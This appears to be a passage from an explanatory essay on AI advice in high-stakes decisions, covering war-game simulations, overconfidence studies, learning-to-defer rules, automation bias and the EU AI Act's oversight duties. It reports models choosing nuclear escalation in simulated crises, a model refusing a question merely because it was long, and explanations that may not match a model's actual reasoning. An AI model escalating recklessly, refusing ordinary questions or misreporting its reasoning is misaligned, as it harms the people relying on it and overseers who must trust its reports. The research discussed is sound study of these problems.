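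It is hard to tell how much the models' own reasoning affected their choices. They wrote their assessments before choosing, so the assessments could have had an influence. In one game, though, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened strategic nuclear strikes on the same turn. Claude had noted a possible error without correcting for it. The remark may also have been a routine answer, since the game asked for a self-assessment on every turn.

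### The case for using models

A crisis may last for days and then require a decision within minutes. Models don't get tired. Rivera and colleagues list other common arguments for using them, including that they process more information than people, work faster and make less emotional decisions.

Having less emotion can be a disadvantage. Payne points out that intense fear affected how Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded in 1962, and suggests that models may lack the horror that helps restrain people. Speed can also be harmful if leaders begin to approve a model's proposals with little thought. Rivera and colleagues warn that the model would then effectively be in charge.

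The case for using models is stronger when people can check the results. Panda and Reddie recommend using models to prepare war games for human players and to help the players think through how an adversary might respond. In a real crisis, a model could list diplomatic options that tired advisers had overlooked. The list could be useful even if the model was poor at choosing between the options, because the advisers could reject the bad ones.

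But adding an option can change how people see the others. In the experiments on war with Iran, the researchers later showed respondents both bombs together. They report that people appalled by a nuclear strike can come to support it as a "lesser evil" when compared with one that would kill millions. A model that listed an extreme option, even one that nobody would choose, could therefore make a smaller nuclear strike seem moderate.

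### What would count as evidence of reliability?

Consistency is the easiest thing to test. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options and changing the countries involved. A model is unreliable if its advice changes with the order of the options, but consistent advice may still be wrong.

Past crises provide another test, but a model has probably read how the famous ones ended. Researchers could disguise the crises, as they did with the Linda problem, but they would still know only the results of what leaders actually did. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence, because experts may share the model's biases and have no nuclear exchanges to learn from.

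Predictions about smaller events are easier to check. A model could forecast whether a government will recall an ambassador or move troops within a week, and researchers could score thousands of these forecasts. Payne scored the models' predictions of each other's moves and found that GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its rivals would be. Good forecasts of ordinary disputes would be encouraging, but leaders may behave differently when they fear a nuclear attack.

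Researchers could also invent crises in which they know the truth, such as whether a missile warning is false. They could randomly assign teams of officials to work with or without a model, put deliberate errors in some of its advice, and count how often each team judged the warning correctly. This would test the people and the model together, which is closer to how governments say they would use one.

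The calculation for the 81 quiet years also applies to tests. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that a team with a model fails less than once in 1,000 crises would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Jensen and colleagues' 380,000 answers can't provide this evidence, because none of the questions had a correct answer. Even 3,000 successes would be evidence only about crises like the invented ones, which are small worlds where the designers have already decided what can happen.

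## What would recognising these limits require?

When there are no outcomes to check, as with advice in a nuclear crisis, a developer can't train a model on the results of its decisions. The developer could still try to train the model to manage its own reasoning well. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues propose this in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026). They call the goal wisdom, which they define as a set of abilities for solving problems that calculation can't solve.

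### Managing one's own reasoning

Johnson and colleagues call such problems intractable, and describe several ways in which a problem can be intractable:

- Its goals can't be put on a single scale, as when a parent weighs money against peace between her children.
- The choice will change what the person wants.
- Nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities.
- The situation keeps changing, or is unlike anything the decision-maker has met.
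- A best answer exists, but finding it would take far too much computing.

People deal with these problems partly through what the team calls object-level strategies, which produce a possible answer. Examples are rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case", stories about how a situation will develop, and formal tools such as risk scores. These strategies often give conflicting answers, so people also need metacognitive strategies to look for missing information, choose between object-level strategies, and check that the result makes sense.

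In one of the team's examples, a leading cardiologist notices that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether his knowledge applies to this unusual case, and then adopts his view. The team argues that current models are weakest at this kind of management.

Ordinary training may not fix this, because it usually scores a model's output and ignores the reasoning behind it. A judge may like an answer that the model reached through bad reasoning. Johnson and colleagues expect such a system to "emulate the decisions of a wise human" without being wise. They suggest training a model first to recognise when a strategy such as humility is appropriate, and then to carry it out. Alternatively, the model could write down both its strategy and its answer, and receive a reward only if both are right. A model that declined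 a question about a fictional organ because the question was long would then receive no reward.

The weakness of this second method is that the strategy a model writes down may not be the one that produced its answer. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models' explanations often don't match their reasoning. The reward could therefore teach a model to give a suitable explanation with a correct answer without using the strategy it describes.

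They also consider changing how models are built. A program could pause the model at set points, measure its uncertainty, and make it try again or seek outside help if its confidence is too low. This would catch some errors, but not confident ones like Jev's on the adapted Linda problem. Other suggestions are to have separately trained models criticise the answer and to label training data by how reliable each source is.

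To test for wisdom, the team would give models detailed dilemmas, including some that an AI agent might face itself, and have experts score their reasoning against criteria set beforehand. The experts would have to decide what counts as wise, which adds another normative assumption. The team accepts that no test can replace real-world experience, and recommends introducing such systems slowly.

One claimed benefit of a wise system is that it would examine its own training data, notice what was missing and work out how any biases arose. The pneumonia records show how hard this would be, because nothing in them explained why so many asthma patients survived. A language model also trained on medical textbooks might guess the reason, but someone would still have to find out how the hospitals had treated those patients.

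Johnson and colleagues also suggest that a cautious system could favour inaction when an action might cause harm. But inaction isn't always safe. Some high-risk patients died after doctors didn't test them for a heart attack.

### Does a model inherit human overconfidence?

A model that learns to monitor its reasoning from human text may be learning from poor examples, because people are often overconfident too. But models' overconfidence doesn't seem to be a simple copy of human overconfidence.

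People tend to overestimate how well they have done on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Someone who gets 30% of a hard quiz right might guess 50%, and after getting 95% of an easy quiz right might guess 90%. Their confidence falls as the task gets harder, but not by enough. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models' stated confidence responded comparatively little to difficulty and was only weakly related to their accuracy. A model with this fault might say 90% for both quizzes.

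How often a model expresses unwarranted certainty also depends on how the researcher asks. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the situations where it should have been uncertain when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. A fixed level of overconfidence, copied from people, would not explain this range.

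*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of models' overconfidence to a small group of internal components that help produce the stated confidence but respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. The paper suggests that training after pretraining may strengthen this tendency, which fits Moon's results for preference training.

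Human text could still contribute to overconfidence. People seldom publish the questions they couldn't answer or the guesses they abandoned, so training data contains far more confident answers than admissions of ignorance. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with different amounts of expressed doubt, which none of these experiments did. Still, the results suggest that developers can reduce overconfidence without finding better-calibrated people to imitate.

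### When to hand a case to a person

The cardiologist's most useful decision was to ask somebody else. Researchers on "learning to defer" try to turn that decision into a calculation.

Older methods gave a model a fixed penalty for declining a case, whatever happened next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out that someone usually has to decide the case anyway, and that this person may do worse than the model. Suppose a model is often wrong about a rare type of skin cancer that lacks the usual dark colour. If the doctor who would otherwise decide these cases is wrong even more often, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

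The decision therefore depends on both error rates. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the lowest error comes from handing over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Their method also allows for a cost of asking. If *e* is an error rate and *c* is the cost of a review, measured in errors, the rule becomes:

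hand over if e_model > e_person + c

Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of a certain kind of case and a person is wrong on 15%. Suppose also that having the person review 100 cases is as undesirable as three errors. If the model keeps 100 cases, it makes 20 errors. If it hands them over, the person makes 15 errors and the review counts as three more, for a total of 18, so the model should hand them over. But if the model estimates its own error rate at 10%, it calculates only ten errors for keeping the cases, and so it keeps them. Any estimate below 18% leads to the same mistake.

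To train a system to follow the rule, Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as one more possible answer. Each training case comes with the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training always raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "hand over" if the expert was right. If η is the probability of the most likely answer and *q* is the probability that the expert is right, a perfectly trained system gives them these shares:

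most likely answer: η / (1 + q)

hand over: q / (1 + q)

In the example, η is 0.80 and *q* is 0.85. If we ignore the cost of review, the shares are 43% and 46%, so the system hands the case over.

Training the two parts together also lets a model specialise. A simple model may be unable to learn two different groups of patients at once. If the expert is perfect on one group, the model can specialise in the other and pass patients in the first group to the expert.

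All of this requires correct answers that don't come from the expert. If a developer trained the system on a judge's bail decisions, the judge would agree with the "correct" answer every time, and the system would learn to hand every case to the judge. Learning to defer can identify whether the system or the expert is more likely to meet a standard, but someone else has to supply the standard.

A similar calculation applies to language models that carry out tasks for people. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a model predicts what the user wants and then either acts or asks. Asking takes some of the user's time, and a wrong action costs more. If the two costs are *a* and *w*, and the model is right with probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. The model should therefore ask when:

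p < 1 − a/w

If asking costs $3 and a mistake costs $20, the threshold is 85%. The paper shows that a constant overestimate shifts the threshold by the same amount. A model that is overconfident by ten percentage points will act when its real chance of being right is only 75%, at an expected cost of $5 instead of $3. As with the scoring rule for abstention, the hard part is getting a realistic value of *p*.

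### The person's error rate changes too

The rule also needs a realistic error rate for the person. If the person and the model would make the same 15 mistakes in 100 cases, dividing the cases between them won't prevent any of those mistakes. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, list differences that can make a combination better than either alone, such as different information, experience or biases. For example, a doctor can see how ill a patient looks, and a model can draw on far more cases than a doctor will meet. They describe the evidence on such combinations as mixed. This is partly because some experiments gave people no information that the model lacked, or used untrained people for expert work.

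People also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. In the early morning they correctly cleared 83% of the scans without cancer, but by late morning only 72%. If the error rate of the person in the earlier example rose from 15% to 25%, the total for handing over 100 cases would be 28 errors, and the model should keep them.

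Mou and colleagues trained systems to follow such changes. In one test, a system sorted photographs with help from simulated experts, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of real annotators. For an expert whose accuracy dropped sharply near the end, allowing for the change raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to about 93.8%. For two other experts, the gains were about two percentage points and one percentage point. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest gain was too uncertain to confirm.

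Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the expert's performance over time. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points, though feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. In a test with chest X-rays, the researchers deliberately exaggerated the effects of fatigue, so those results don't show how much a hospital would gain. The system also has a selective-labels problem, because it gets data on the expert's performance only from the cases it hands over. If it stops handing cases to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert has recovered.

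Handing cases over to people can change how well those people perform. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for handing over chest X-rays, including some showing a rare condition that appeared in about 3% of the training images. When the systems passed on 10% of all cases, they passed on between 38% and 48% of those with the rare condition. That may be sensible, because the model has seen few examples of it, but the person then receives an unusual mix of cases without knowing it.

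The team tested the effect of such a mixture by having 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some people saw equal numbers of each, and others saw 90% of one kind. People did worse on whichever kind was more common. For example, they were right about smooth galaxies 72% of the time with an even mixture, but only 62% of the time when 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

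Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mixture and changed correct answers after a long run of the same answer. Their analysis of those changes supports this but was exploratory. Participants who saw mostly smooth galaxies still correctly classified 86% of the rare non-smooth ones, so they didn't become worse at everything. The participants were members of the public who received no feedback, so trained doctors might react differently. Still, a developer who measures a person's error rate on ordinary cases can't assume it will be the same on the cases a model passes on.

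### Do people catch a model's mistakes?

In many workplaces the model gives an answer rather than handing over the case, and a person decides whether to accept the answer. That person can fail by accepting a bad answer (automation bias) or by rejecting a good one (algorithm aversion).

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how a model's advice affected medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments made with the advice, the experts reversed their first judgement to agree with the model 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

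The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, calculated by dividing the 38 cases in which experts gave way to bad advice by all 560 assessments. This understates how often experts gave way when the advice was bad, because the model was right in many of the 560. If the model had contradicted a correct first judgement 100 times, for instance, the experts would have given way in 38% of those cases.

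People can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point. It found automation bias in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook a problem the system fails to mention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as another form of automation bias, seen in aviation and monitoring work. According to the report, the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

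Both kinds of failure matter in deciding whether review is worthwhile. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects five of its ten errors but also replaces eight of its right answers with wrong ones. That leaves 87 correct decisions, fewer than the model would have made alone. A reviewer who caught the same five errors and overruled only two right answers would raise the total to 93.

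### What European law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Their developers must design them so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
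- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer misses 40% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 16% will get past both. If they tend to miss the same false matches, the second reviewer helps much less.

These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and some work in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would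 not regulate advice in a nuclear crisis.

Article 14 gives overseers the means to correct a system, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. It mentions the danger of relying on a system too much but not the danger of rejecting good advice. People who are aware of a bias can also still be affected by it. To find out whether its oversight worked, a hospital would have to put known errors among the model's answers and count how many the doctors found and how many correct answers they rejected.

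### Would better models be enough?

If models keep improving, they may eventually need little of this help. Training on checkable outcomes already lets a model outdo the people it learned from, and developers can train its confidence the same way, because they can check whether its answers were right. But models that give better answers haven't always been better at recognising their own limits, as GPT-6 Sol's trouble with unanswerable medical questions showed.

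Ben Recht, a computer scientist, doubts that better models can overcome every limit. In Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, the political scientist Henry Farrell reviews Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* (2026), which traces the idea of mathematical rationality to the 1940s and 1950s. Recht argues that methods such as optimisation and machine learning work best in a "sweet spot" of problems that are too messy for an exact formula but regular enough to predict. Chip design became such a problem when engineers built chips from standard parts and let an algorithm look for good arrangements. Faster chips then ran better algorithms, which helped design still faster chips.

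A city is harder to optimise because its residents want different things. Farrell gives the example of a council that can afford a playground or a fire station, but not both. An algorithm can estimate the effects of each, but however accurate its estimates are, it can't identify the better choice until someone decides how much a playground is worth compared with a lower risk of fire.

Recht also warns against treating test results as proof that machines reason better than people in general. The psychologist Paul Meehl found that statistical formulas often predicted outcomes more accurately than experts. According to Recht, this holds where there are clear outcomes, good data and similar past cases. Those conditions also make it possible to train and test a model. Farrell concludes that the tests favour the tasks that computers do well, and so hide the weaknesses of the whole approach from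 the people who rely on them.

This is a good reason not to extend the results of the bail study to nuclear crises. But it doesn't show that people do better where nobody can measure success, since nobody can measure theirs either. Farrell accepts that engineers keep expanding the sweet spot, and that self-driving cars now cope with many more situations than they once did, although nobody has reduced good driving to a simple score. He adds that often the only way to know whether machine learning will work on a problem is to try it.

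Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a more fundamental objection in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning": manipulating representations such as numbers and words, often much better than people can. Judgment, as he used the word, also requires a commitment to the world those representations describe. A doctor with judgment knows that a patient's record can be wrong, cares whether it is, and takes responsibility for what happens. Smith thought more data and computing power would improve reckoning but not turn it into judgment.

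The pneumonia project seems to fit this distinction, because the doctors thought about the patients behind the records. However, the model had only a table of measurements, while the doctors also knew how hospitals treat asthma. The difference may therefore have been in information rather than commitment.

Functionalists, who define a mental state by what causes it and what it does, would reject Smith's extra requirement. On their view, a system that reliably detects and corrects for its own errors recognises its limits. If caring about the truth makes a doctor check how patients were treated, researchers can test whether a model makes the same check. Patients are no worse off with a model that doesn't care if caring has no effect on what anyone does.

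This reply depends on what counts as reliable. A model might pass every available test by imitating wise answers, then fail on a new kind of case. Functionalists can agree that the failure shows the model never had the ability to recognise its limits. They would therefore want tests with disguised problems, unfamiliar cases and no hint that anything is wrong. Smith's followers could reply that only a system with real commitment to the world would keep passing such tests. Researchers can check that prediction where the right answers are known.

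Responsibility is harder to reduce to reliability. A judge who jails someone can be made to explain the decision and can lose their job over it. A defendant may reasonably want such a person to decide, even if a model would make fewer mistakes. But this argument is about how courts should work, and it would apply just as much to a model that knew its limits perfectly.
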